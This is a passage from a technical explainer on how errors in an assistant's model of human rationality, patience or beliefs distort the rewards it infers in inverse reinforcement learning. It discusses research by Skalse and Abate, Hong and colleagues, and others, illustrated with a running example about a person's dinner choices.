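Real people make systematic mistakes, which no value of β describes correctly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who cared too little about the future, people who judged an experience mostly by its most intense moment, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. A fitted β̂ reduced regret for the first two groups but made no real difference for the optimists and pessimists. Even when the fitted β̂ helped, the robot often did far worse than one that knew the true bias.

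When the short-sighted people's true discount rate was 0.1, the Boltzmann model fitted their behaviour almost perfectly, and the fitted β̂ hardly varied from one reward function to another. The robot still did worse than one that knew about the short-sightedness, because nearly all the candidate reward functions fitted the behaviour about equally well, and so the robot couldn't use the fit to identify the true one. Fitting β̂ seems to help mainly by making the robot trust unreliable feedback less.

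The researchers also ran a small study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the controls for demonstrations slippery so that even a careful person would go off course. To test each reward function, they fitted β̂ to the person's feedback on the other four. Compared with the default of 1, the fitted values improved results from demonstrations and did not worsen results from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

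The advantage was largest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for, because β̂ then affects what it asks as well as how it interprets the answers. A demonstration is a choice among every possible route, so a careful person's demonstration is very informative, while a careless person's will probably reveal little about what they want. A comparison limits the person to two routes that the robot has picked to be informative. In simulation, it was better to ask noisy people for comparisons and more rational people for demonstrations, even when the person was equally rational at both.

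Seven people is a small sample, and the method depends on telling people what to want and trusting them to act on it. That is easy in a grid of coloured squares, but it would be much harder to tell Nora to want takeaway for a week and measure how reliably she orders it.

### Combining feedback of different reliability

A single wrong β scales every inferred preference up or down by the same factor. But when an assistant combines two sources of feedback, it can misjudge β differently for each and so scale the preferences it infers from them by different factors.

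Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give the standard way to combine choices from several people. The assistant applies the Boltzmann formula to each person's choices, using that person's own β, and multiplies the probabilities together. They prove that with enough random questions, the assistant's belief converges on the true preferences. They assume that the assistant knows every β in advance.

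Suppose Nora's assistant starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer cooking to takeaway by 1 or takeaway to cooking by 1. She fills in questionnaires carefully, with β = 2, and orders dinner late at night, with β = 0.5. She has given two questionnaire answers in favour of cooking and ordered takeaway on five nights. Each observation moves the log odds by its β toward the option she chose, so the total is 2 × 2 − 5 × 0.5 = 1.5 in favour of cooking, and the assistant is 82% sure that she prefers to cook.

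| Assumed β for questionnaires | Assumed β for late orders | Log odds for cooking | Belief that she prefers cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 0.5 (true) | 1.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 1 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | −3.0 | 5% |

Doubling both β values makes the assistant too sure, and halving them makes it not sure enough, but either way it still decides to cook. Giving both sources the same β changes its decision, because five careless orders then count for more than two careful answers, and the assistant becomes 95% sure of the wrong conclusion.

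More data would correct this mistake. If Nora prefers cooking by 1, she will choose it on 62% of nights even when she is careless, so over time both sources will indicate that she prefers cooking.

More data does not help if the two sources are about different things. Suppose the questionnaires are about taste, and Nora prefers the taste of home cooking to takeaway by 1. Her late-night behaviour shows how much she dislikes washing up, which lowers the value of cooking by 1.5, so takeaway is better overall by 0.5. An assistant that assumes β = 1 for both sources multiplies each value by the source's true β, which is 2 for the questionnaires and 0.5 for the late-night behaviour. Even with more data, it will keep inferring that the taste is worth 2 and that washing up subtracts 0.75, and so conclude that cooking is better by 1.25.

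In this version the assistant gives too much weight to the questionnaires, whereas with seven observations it gave too much to the late orders. Both mistakes come from the same wrong assumption. When the assistant has little data and is estimating which option Nora prefers, it trusts a source more if it thinks she was careful. When it has plenty of data and is estimating how much she prefers that option, it infers a weaker preference from a source if it thinks she was careful. This is because a careful person who picks the same option 88% of the time needs only a small gap between the options to choose that consistently, while a careless person needs a larger one.

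*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives the size of this error for a planner who combines several people's preferences into a joint decision. The planner's estimate of how much someone prefers one option to another has two errors. The first comes from seeing too few comparisons and shrinks as more arrive. The second comes from misjudging β, which is higher when a person's choices are less noisy. It equals the true gap multiplied by |β̂ − β| / β̂, where β̂ is the planner's estimate of β, and it shrinks only if that estimate improves. Assuming half the true β doubles the inferred gap, and assuming twice the true β halves it. A planner who takes a careful person for a careless one will therefore overestimate how much that person has at stake and give them too much influence over the decision.

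The Boltzmann formula also explains why it can be worth consulting someone who makes mistakes. Barnett and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational person always picks the better option, so their choices never show how much better it is. If a person sometimes confuses options of similar value, how often they do so shows how close the options are. Barnett and colleagues found that asking the less rational person was often more informative. The assistant can interpret those mistakes correctly only if it knows how often to expect them.

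The assistant can't work out a person's β from one source, because β is always multiplied by the strength of the person's preferences. With two sources on the same question, it can work out the ratio between their β values, which is what it needs to weigh them against each other. If Nora favours cooking in 88% of questionnaires and on 62% of nights, the log odds are 2 and 0.5, so her β is four times as high for the questionnaires, however strongly she prefers cooking. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) includes a procedure for estimating each person's β, so the system doesn't have to know it beforehand. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives each comparison its own β, according to how reliable that answer is likely to be.

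### A loss that grows with the square of the error

Skalse and Abate's results say whether an error in β changes the ranking, and give no loss for an error of a given size. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply one for a particular kind of assistant. If the demonstrator's true level is β and the assistant assumes β̂, the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of what the assistant counts as optimal by at most

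(β / β̂ − 1)² × C.

The constant C depends on how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour responds to the rewards. Doubling the relative error in β quadruples the limit on the loss. An assistant that learns from these demonstrations incurs this loss, up to a constant factor, on top of the usual error from limited data. Villin and colleagues note that no number of demonstrations removes the loss caused by the error in β.

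This is compatible with the finding that an error in β does no harm when data is unlimited, because the two results assume the assistant acts in different ways. Skalse and Abate ask whether it would find the best policy, and stretching the rewards doesn't change which policy is best. Villin and colleagues study an assistant that acts somewhat randomly because its goal includes a bonus for randomness as well as the reward. Stretching the rewards makes the bonus relatively less important, so the assistant acts less randomly than it should. Its score on that goal peaks smoothly at the best amount of randomness, so, as with the slice of cake in the previous section, a small step away from that amount causes a loss proportional to the square of the step.

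In the example of the three dinners, suppose the assistant assumes β = 1 and values randomness accordingly. Nora's behaviour then falls short of the assistant's optimum by 0.002 if her true β is 1.1, and by 0.007 if it is 1.2. These losses are very small, given that cooking is worth 1 more than takeaway.

The bound assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the assistant already knows. It also assumes that the demonstrator behaves exactly as the maximum causal entropy model predicts for some reward function close to the true one, which rules out most systematic biases. The closeness requirement is strict because the permitted distance shrinks with roughly the square of the number of steps in the task. For a ten-step task, with the features, the reward weights and β̂ all of size 1, the requirement is certain to hold only if the assumed β is within about 1% of the true one.

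## Misjudging a person's patience or beliefs about the world

Misjudging a person's patience can change the ranking of policies, whereas an error in β can leave it intact. Published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so an assistant will rarely have the rate exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a tiny error in the rate can leave the inferred reward function far from the true one. They prove the same for an assistant that is slightly wrong about what the person expects their actions to lead to. How much this matters depends on how the distance between reward functions is measured and on what the assistant does with the inferred one.

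### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Straight-line distance, the obvious measure of how far apart two reward functions are, can be badly misleading. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the functions at every point. Suppose Nora values cooking at 3, takeaway at 2 and toast at 0. Doubling these values to 6, 4 and 0 would change none of her decisions, but the two sets of values are 3.6 apart. Values of 0.03, 0.02 and 0 are only 0.07 from their negatives, which rank the dinners in the opposite order.

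Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of measures that remove irrelevant differences first. The version in Skalse and Abate's theorems works like this:

1. Potential shaping (which moves reward earlier or later so that it cancels after discounting) and redistribution over next states never affect the policy ordering. So replace each reward function with the smallest one that these two changes can turn it into. If all of Nora's evenings are alike, this just means subtracting the average, which turns 3, 2 and 0 into 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67.
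2. Divide the result by its own length, so that the strength of the preferences no longer counts. Nora's values become 0.62, 0.15 and −0.77.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that makes every policy equally good is 0.5 away from any that ranks some policies above others. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula the angle between them is 60 degrees, and orthogonal reward functions are 0.71 apart.

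The table applies this measure to the dinner choices from the previous section, where the assistant assumed β = 1. The worst loss is the most an assistant could lose by using the inferred values to choose between two policies. It is given as a fraction of 3, the difference in value between Nora's best and worst dinners.

| How often Nora picks cooking, takeaway, toast | STARC distance from her true values | Worst loss | Best dinner right? |
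|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 33%, 12% | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| 50%, 45%, 5% | 0.15 | 29% | Yes |
| 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.23 | 43% | No |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 0.63 | 87% | Yes |

The inferred values in the last row are the furthest from the truth but still rank cooking first, while those in the row above are much closer but rank takeaway first. A large STARC distance therefore means that some choice between policies would go badly wrong, but not necessarily the one the assistant faces.

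Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst loss, as a share of everything at stake, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance, with constants that depend on the environment. Any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to a constant factor. They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments, measuring only the loss from following the best policy for the wrong reward function. The correlation between distance and loss was 0.86 for one STARC measure and 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier measure that does not remove redistribution over next states.

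### A small error about patience

The extra rewards from potential shaping cancel out only at the discount rate used to calculate them. Suppose that rate is 0.95 and the state "leftovers in the fridge" has a potential of 1,000. Cooking then adds 950 to Nora's reward tonight, and eating the leftovers subtracts 1,000 tomorrow, which is equivalent to subtracting 950 tonight. Someone who discounts at 0.95 behaves the same with or without these extra rewards, so an assistant that assumes Nora discounts at 0.95 cannot rule them out by watching her.

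At a rate of 0.94, tomorrow's cost is worth only 940 tonight. Each visit to the state now pays

1000 × (0.95 − 0.94) = 10.

Nora's dinners differ in value by at most 3, so this outweighs everything she cares about. A potential of −1,000 would instead subtract 10 from the value of each visit. If the two rates differed by only 0.0001, a potential of 100,000 would have an effect of the same size.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong at all, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. This holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next, and for every human model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping, including the optimal, Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

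The figure of 0.5 comes from this argument. Suppose two people discount at 0.94. One wants only a set of extra rewards that cancel out at that rate, and the other wants the negatives of those rewards, so they behave identically. At 0.95, their reward functions rank policies in opposite orders and are therefore 1 apart. The assistant infers the same reward function from their identical behaviour, and it must be at least 0.5 from one of theirs.

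In that argument, the assistant ranks policies at its own discount rate, 0.95. Ranking them at the person's rate, 0.94, does not help, because the assistant cannot use its model to detect extra rewards that cancel at 0.95, and those rewards affect the ranking at 0.94. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate show that an assistant with the wrong discount rate cannot even be sure of finding the right optimal policy.

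### When the error cancels out

These theorems compare the true and inferred reward functions at the same discount rate. An assistant that has misjudged the person's patience may instead plan with the same wrong rate it used to infer the rewards. If it also faces the same choices as the person it watched, the error in its planning cancels the error in its inference.

This follows from the Boltzmann formula, in which the person's choice probabilities determine the differences in value between the actions in each state. The assistant looks for rewards that reproduce those probabilities under its own discount rate. With enough data, it gets the differences right, up to a common factor if β is wrong, so it picks the action that is best for the person.

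The impatient Nora from the first section values leftovers at 2.5 but has a discount rate of 0.3, so cooking is worth only 1.75 to her. The assistant knows that tonight's meal is worth 1 to her if she cooks and 2 if she gets a takeaway, but it assumes a discount rate of 0.8. To explain her choices, it infers that she values leftovers at 0.94, because 1 + 0.8 × 0.94 is also 1.75. It books a takeaway, which is what she would want.

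Suppose a neighbour offers Nora a plate of leftovers to eat tonight. The leftovers are worth 2.5 to her, but the assistant thinks they are worth 0.94 and books a takeaway worth 2, so she loses 0.5. The same thing went wrong in the biscuit example, where the person had to wait three steps for the cake but the assistant could hand it over at once.

Even an assistant that knows exactly how patient a person is may not know what to do if it plans with a different discount rate. Skalse and Abate show in the longer paper that behaviour at one rate always fits pairs of reward functions that rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders at another.

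### Errors about what actions lead to

A person's choices also depend on what they think will happen. If Nora believes that takeaway usually arrives cold, she may avoid it even though she loves it hot. An assistant that doesn't know about this belief may conclude that she dislikes takeaway.

Small errors about a person's beliefs can also be dangerous, because of redistribution over next states. Suppose the assistant assumes Nora expects half of all deliveries to arrive hot. Under that assumption, an extra reward of 500 for a hot delivery and −500 for a cold one would average zero, so the assistant could not detect it from her behaviour. If she actually expects 51% to arrive hot, the same rewards average 0.51 × 500 − 0.49 × 500 = 10. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward function is again not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, even if the assumed and actual beliefs differ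 about just one action in one state.

The paper's most intuitive example is a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another could give −1 for a step straight right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Under both, the average reward is 1 for trying to go right and 0 for trying to go up or down, so the robot behaves the same way with either reward function. If the floor stops being slippery, the robot goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

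The longer paper extends this to any human model that predicts behaviour from the values of actions under optimal play. Modelling people's mistakes more realistically would not help if the model still started from those values and got the person's expectations wrong.

### Small changes in behaviour

An assistant's human model may also get choice probabilities slightly wrong for no particular reason. Even with a perfect model, the assistant has to estimate how often a person does something from a limited number of observations. Skalse and Abate prove that a human model is safe against such small discrepancies exactly when reward functions that are far apart always produce clearly different behaviour. They also prove that no continuous human model, meaning one whose predictions never jump as the rewards change, has this property. This includes the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

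The problem comes from weak preferences. With β = 1, someone who prefers cooking to takeaway by 0.02 cooks on 50.5% of nights, and someone with the opposite preference cooks on 49.5%. An error of one percentage point is therefore enough to confuse the two. The STARC distance between their reward functions is 1, the maximum, but an assistant that confuses them loses only 0.02 a night. STARC distance doesn't depend on the strength of preferences, so it is just as large for this mistake as for confusing someone who loves cooking with someone who hates it.

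Requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't exclude weak preferences, because potential shaping can make a reward function as large as required without affecting behaviour. It would work better to limit the size after step 1 of the STARC calculation, which removes the shaping. If the remaining rewards had both a lower and an upper limit, a Boltzmann model would be safe against sufficiently small changes in behaviour. The upper limit matters because someone with very strong preferences almost never picks their second or third choice, which makes it hard to tell which is which.

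### How likely the worst case is

All these results concern guarantees over every possible reward function, so a single bad pair breaks a guarantee. A reward function that gives someone 950 for putting food in the fridge and takes away 1,000 for eating it is unrealistic, and an assistant that starts out expecting moderate or simple rewards would be unlikely to infer it. Skalse and Abate point out that if a guarantee holds for a set of reward functions that very probably contains the true one, and the assistant chooses from that set, the inferred reward function will very probably be close to the true one.

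Limiting the size of rewards also limits the harm from an error in the discount rate. If the extra rewards for entering or leaving a state can't exceed 10, a potential on that state alone can't exceed about 10 either, and an error of 0.01 in the discount rate changes the value of each visit by about 0.1 at most. The STARC distance can still be large, because it measures loss as a share of what is at stake. Other measures of error give bounds that shrink as the mistake gets smaller, as the next section explains.

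Restricting the possible reward functions can remove the problem entirely. Suppose the assistant knows that Nora cares about only one transition, eating leftovers, and only has to learn how much. Any positive value gives the same ordering of policies, so a wrong discount rate can distort the value without affecting what the assistant should do. Potential shaping can't interfere because it would have to put rewards on other transitions, which the restriction rules out.

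But the restriction has to be true, and it has to rule out the reward functions that would lead the assistant to a wrong decision. In the biscuit example, the assistant considered only two reward functions, one of which was correct, but a mistake about patience still made it hand over the wrong food.

### Learning from someone in a different environment

Skalse and Abate recommend developing methods that can cope with a wrong model. They cite *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, in which Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) study an assistant that learns from a demonstrator in one environment and acts in another. For example, a self-driving car might learn from someone driving a different car. The assistant chooses a policy that visits each state as often as the demonstrator did and is otherwise as random as possible.

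They prove that the mismatch lowers the value of the assistant's policy by at most

γ × R_max × D / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest total difference between the two environments in the outcome probabilities of any one action. If one percentage point moves from one outcome to another, D is 0.02. With that D, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ at 0.9, the limit is 1.8, while the best and worst conceivable policies can be up to 20 apart. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 198 and the policies can be up to 200 apart, so the limit guarantees almost nothing.

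This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems because it limits the loss from the assistant's policy, not the distance between reward functions. It also assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and that the assistant can match the demonstrator's visits in its own environment.

Matching how often a demonstrator visits each state can itself cause mistakes. In an example from Viano and colleagues, a demonstrator always heads for a good state, worth 1 per step, but sometimes slips into a bad one, worth −1. Suppose this happens 10% of the time. Nobody slips in the assistant's environment, so the assistant can match the demonstrator's visits only by entering the bad state on purpose 10% of the time, which loses a fifth of the achievable value.

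Viano and colleagues solve this by training the assistant against an imaginary opponent that occasionally takes control and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent takes control 10% of the time, its moves account for all the visits to the bad state, so the assistant learns to head for the good state every time and loses nothing.

In tests on five grid worlds and one continuous environment, the method generally did better than the standard method as the demonstrator's environment became noisier, but sometimes did slightly worse when there was little noise. It also needs a rough estimate of the mismatch to set the opponent's strength. If the opponent is too weak, most of the problem remains, and if it is too strong, the assistant becomes overcautious.

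The method was not designed for false beliefs. A person who wrongly thinks the floor is slippery acts in the same environment as the assistant, and an assistant that matched their visits would copy any detours the belief caused.

### People whose patience changes over time

So far the person has discounted every step of delay at the same rate. Many behavioural experiments suggest that people instead discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1 / (1 + kt), where k > 0. This means they discount steeply at first and more gently later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show how this can affect a plan.

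Buying a gym membership has a utility of −1, exercising on the next step has a utility of −16, and the benefits on the step after that have a utility of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which beats going home, worth 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better.

Skalse and Abate describe three ways to respond. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership expecting to exercise, then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never buys the membership. All three have the same rewards and the same discounting, so an assistant that knows both can still predict the wrong behaviour. It is also unclear how an assistant should help at the gym, since the person's earlier and later judgements conflict.

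Suppose a developer wants the assistant to learn from such a person but plan with a constant discount rate, so that its plans stay consistent. Skalse and Abate show that the person's behaviour may not contain enough information for this, even if the assistant has unlimited data and a correct human model. In almost any environment with a fixed limit on the number of steps, every reward function has a counterpart that leads to the same behaviour but has different optimal policies at the constant rate. This is true of every constant rate except the one that matches the person's discounting over the first step (0.5 when k = 1), and even at that rate some environments cause the same problem.

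They leave open how much harm an assistant does by assuming a constant discount rate when the person discounts hyperbolically. The gym example gives some idea. Suppose an assistant assumes a constant rate and perfect rationality, and watches a naïve person buy a membership and go home. If it knows that going home is worth 0, it can explain the purchase only by concluding that buying a membership costs nothing or is enjoyable in itself. It might then buy the person another membership.

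## When inferred preferences are off only in proportion to the model's error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that improving a human model does not, in general, guarantee that the assistant's inferences will improve. It also gives a condition under which they will.

They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's behaviour, which is a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If the person takes action a with probability p(a) and the model predicts q(a), the divergence is

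KL = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)).

It is zero when the model is exactly right. If Nora cooks on 78% of nights and the model predicts 73%, it is about 0.006.

The reward function depends on one or more unknown numbers, θ. The assistant picks the θ that makes the observed behaviour most probable under its model of the human. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between this θ and the true one.

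### A person who differs only where the assistant looks

The negative theorem is about continuous actions, such as how far to turn a dial. It holds for any human model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the KL divergence between the model and the person, however small. A person could stay within that limit in every state and under every reward function, and their most likely actions could be exactly the ones observed, while their true θ differs from the inferred one by at least half the width of the range of possible values.

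The proof constructs this person:

1. The assistant infers some θ̂ from the data. Choose a true θ as far from θ̂ as the range allows.
2. Let the person behave exactly as the model predicts under every other reward function. Under the true one, they also have a special liking for a tiny window around each observed action.
3. Someone who knew about the windows would take the observed actions as strong evidence for the true θ. The assistant doesn't know about them, so it still infers θ̂.
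4. Make the windows narrower. The person now lands in them less often, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the assistant's inference stays the same.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a single action. A person chooses a setting a between 0 and 1. The setting is worth a^θ(1 − a)^(1 − θ) to them, so the best choice is a = θ. The assistant assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, which is correct unless θ is below 0.001. Below that threshold, the person is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in one very small range.

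Suppose θ is almost 0, the window surrounds 0.99, and the assistant sees the person choose 0.99. Under the assistant's model, that choice is 2.7 times as likely if θ is close to 1 as if it is close to 0, so the assistant infers that θ is close to 1. This inference is nearly as wrong as possible, even though the KL divergence is only about 0.01 if the window is a trillionth wide.

Only about one in 1,700 of this person's choices would fall in the window. Nearly all the others would look like those of someone with θ close to 0, so the assistant would soon correct its mistake. Hong and colleagues also consider the case unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to coincide with the data.

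### The condition that keeps errors small

The positive theorem requires *strong log-concavity*. For every action in every state, the logarithm of the action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)θ², for some positive number c. So once an increase in θ has made an action less likely, a further increase can't make it more likely again. No part of the curve is straight either, so exactly one θ fits the data best, and the fit gets steadily worse on either side.

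If both the person and the human model meet this condition, then on average

(error in θ)² ≤ (2/c) × KL.

The KL divergence here is an average over the states the person visits under their true reward function, so even large model errors about situations that never arise don't affect the bound.

One step in Hong and colleagues' proof is faulty, because it treats an average over the person's actual behaviour as if the person had a different reward function. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound, and it needs the condition only for the assistant's model:

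1. Call the negative logarithm of an action's predicted probability its surprise. The assistant picks the θ̂ with the lowest average surprise.
2. Average surprise is the unpredictability of the person's own behaviour plus the KL divergence of the prediction from it. The unpredictability is the same for every θ. At the true θ, the divergence is the human model's error, and at θ̂ it cannot be less than zero. Moving from the true θ to θ̂ therefore lowers the average surprise by at most KL.
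3. Strong log-concavity makes average surprise a bowl with its lowest point at θ̂. At a distance d from that point, it is higher by at least (c/2)d².
4. So (c/2)d² ≤ KL, which rearranges to the bound.

For example, let θ be how much more Nora values cooking than takeaway, and suppose its true value is 1. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that she cooks on 73% of nights. The table shows what happens if she actually cooks more often. The last two columns give the largest error the theorem allows, depending on how strong the assistant thinks her preference could be.

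| Nora cooks on | KL divergence | Inferred θ | Error | Limit if θ is between −2 and 2 | Limit if θ is between −5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of nights | 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 78% of nights | 0.006 | 1.27 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 85% of nights | 0.041 | 1.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 3.5 |

The error in θ grows roughly in proportion to the error in the predicted probability. This fits the theorem, which limits the squared error in θ in terms of KL, because for small errors KL grows with the square of the gap between the probabilities.

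The limits are looser in the last column because c is smaller. Someone with a very strong preference almost always makes the same choice, so making the preference even stronger hardly changes their behaviour, and the curve is nearly flat. If preferences could be arbitrarily strong, no positive c would work, so a Boltzmann model can meet the condition only if the strength of the person's preferences is limited.

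The condition can also fail when a person plans ahead. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and θ is between 0 and 10. Moving up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, and is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6. If the only alternative is worth 6 and β is 1, the person moves up 88% of the time when θ is 2 or 8, but 27% of the time when it is 5. An assistant that sees frequent moves up can therefore explain them equally well with a θ of 2 or 8. If its other evidence favours 2 only slightly, a tiny error in the human model can make 8 fit better.

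### Bounds for false beliefs and short-sightedness

Applying the theorem requires a value for the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues bound it for two biases, assuming that the person otherwise behaves as the maximum causal entropy model predicts.

If the person has false beliefs about what actions lead to,

KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)².

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and Δ is the largest total difference, for any one action, between the outcome probabilities the person believes in and those the assistant assumes. If the person is more short-sighted than the assistant thinks, with a true discount rate of γ and an assumed rate of γ̂,

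KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ)).

Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are far too loose to be useful for realistic errors. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, an assumed discount rate of 0.95 and a true rate of 0.90, the second limit is 100. Even a model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a KL divergence of at most 1.6 from anyone's behaviour. The limit falls to 1.6 only when the true rate is within about 0.0004 of the assumed one.

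The limit for false beliefs has the same problem. If γ is 0.9 and the person's probabilities are off by one percentage point, Δ is 0.02 and the limit is 20. These formulas show that small biases do limited harm, but a developer would have to measure the divergence directly to know how much harm they do.

### What happened in the experiments

In the first experiments, simulated people moved around three small gridworlds. Each had a goal worth an unknown θ, a waypoint worth 1 whose position differed between grids, and lava worth nothing. Reaching any of these ended the journey, and on 30% of moves the person slipped in a direction they hadn't chosen. The true θ was 3, and the assistant considered 64 values between 1 and 4.

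The assistant assumed a noisily optimal person. Hong and colleagues gave each simulated person one of two biases and gradually strengthened it. Some people underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal even when the waypoint was closer and safer. Others were too short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The researchers calculated the behaviour exactly, so limited data did not affect the results.

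As either bias grew, the KL divergence and the error in θ also grew, without sudden jumps. The error in θ grew less than proportionally to the divergence, which predicted it better than the size of the bias did. The same misjudgement about slipping distorted θ more in one grid than in the others, but it also changed behaviour more there.

The second set of experiments used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown θ was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push them sideways. Others were still learning the game, which the researchers simulated by stopping their training early. With 10,000 observations in each dataset, the results followed the same pattern as in the gridworlds.

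Ten real people then played a version with simpler controls. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their combined play and treated it as the true human behaviour. The assistant's human model was a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one. As the researchers increased the share of the imitation policy, both the KL divergence and the error in θ fell.

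This last result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The improved models moved in a straight line towards the policy that had generated the data, while a developer's improvements might fix one bias and leave another untouched. In every experiment, the assistant also had only one number to learn. Hong and colleagues take the results as evidence that many natural biases satisfy their condition, but they don't report a value of c for any of the experiments.

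### Why the optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible

In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate object to this work's use of the straight-line distance between two reward functions, which can be tiny even if the functions rank all policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, although real data usually fit many, and never establish when strong log-concavity should hold.

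The objection about distance matters less when θ is a single number with a clear meaning, such as the value of a goal. Even then, an error changes the assistant's decision only if the inferred and true values fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary. If the assistant should try for the goal only when θ is above 2, inferring 1.9 when the truth is 2.1 changes its choice, but the larger error of inferring 4 when the truth is 3 does not.

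The other two objections explain why the two groups reach such different conclusions. Potential shaping doesn't change a Boltzmann model's predictions, so the log-probability is flat in that direction and c is zero. An assistant that considers every possible reward function therefore never meets Hong and colleagues' condition. Skalse and Abate's theorems about discount rates and beliefs allow for every reward function, so they apply where the positive theorem does not.

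Nora's leftovers are an example of how much difference one more unknown can make. She values cooking tonight at 1 and leftovers tomorrow at 2.5. Her discount rate is 0.75, so cooking is worth 1 + 0.75 × 2.5 = 2.875 to her. The assistant assumes her rate is 0.8.

- *One unknown.* The assistant knows that tonight's cooking is worth 1. It infers that leftovers are worth 2.34, because 1 + 0.8 × 2.34 is about 2.875. The error is 0.16, and it would shrink in proportion to the error in the discount rate.
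- *Two unknowns.* The assistant knows neither value. It could infer that leftovers are worth 1,000 and that cooking tonight is worth −797, since this also adds up to about 2.875 at a rate of 0.8.

If the assistant later learns Nora's true discount rate and uses it to plan, cooking is worth 2.76 under the first estimate, which is nearly right, and −47 under the second.

Most real assistants would have more to learn than the value of one goal, but they could still rule out absurd reward functions. In these intermediate cases, the theorem is weak because c depends on the combination of preferences that affects behaviour least. If one combination barely affects what a person does, c is tiny and the bound becomes useless, even for preferences that the person reveals clearly.

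In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) weight the error in each direction by how sharply the fit worsens in that direction, rather than relying on this single worst case. A large error therefore gets little weight if it hardly affects predicted behaviour. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the squared error measured this way shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Their guarantees also cover wrong human models, although the best-fitting reward function under a wrong model may not be the true one.

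*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes inferring rewards without a fixed human model. Developers would collect behaviour on tasks where they already know the reward, and train a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour.

### Acting on the inferred reward somewhere new

Neither Hong and colleagues nor Skalse and Abate measure how much value an assistant would lose by acting on its inferred reward in a new environment. This matters because acting in new situations is a main reason to infer rewards; in a familiar environment, the assistant could often just copy the person. Hong and colleagues argue that they cannot put an upper limit on the loss without knowing the new environment, because some environments greatly amplify small errors in the reward. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate likewise conclude that a reward learned using the standard human models is not guaranteed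 to transfer safely.

A loose limit does exist if rewards change smoothly with θ. Suppose an error of d in θ changes the reward for any step by at most Kd. The discounted total for any policy is then wrong by at most Kd / (1 − γ). Regret is at most twice the largest error in these totals, so in any environment it is at most

2Kd / (1 − γ),

provided that the assistant knows how the new environment works and plans well. With K = 1, γ = 0.9 and the error of 0.27 from the table, the limit is 5.4. If rewards range from −2 to 2, policies can differ in value by up to 40, so this rules out the worst outcomes but still allows a substantial loss.

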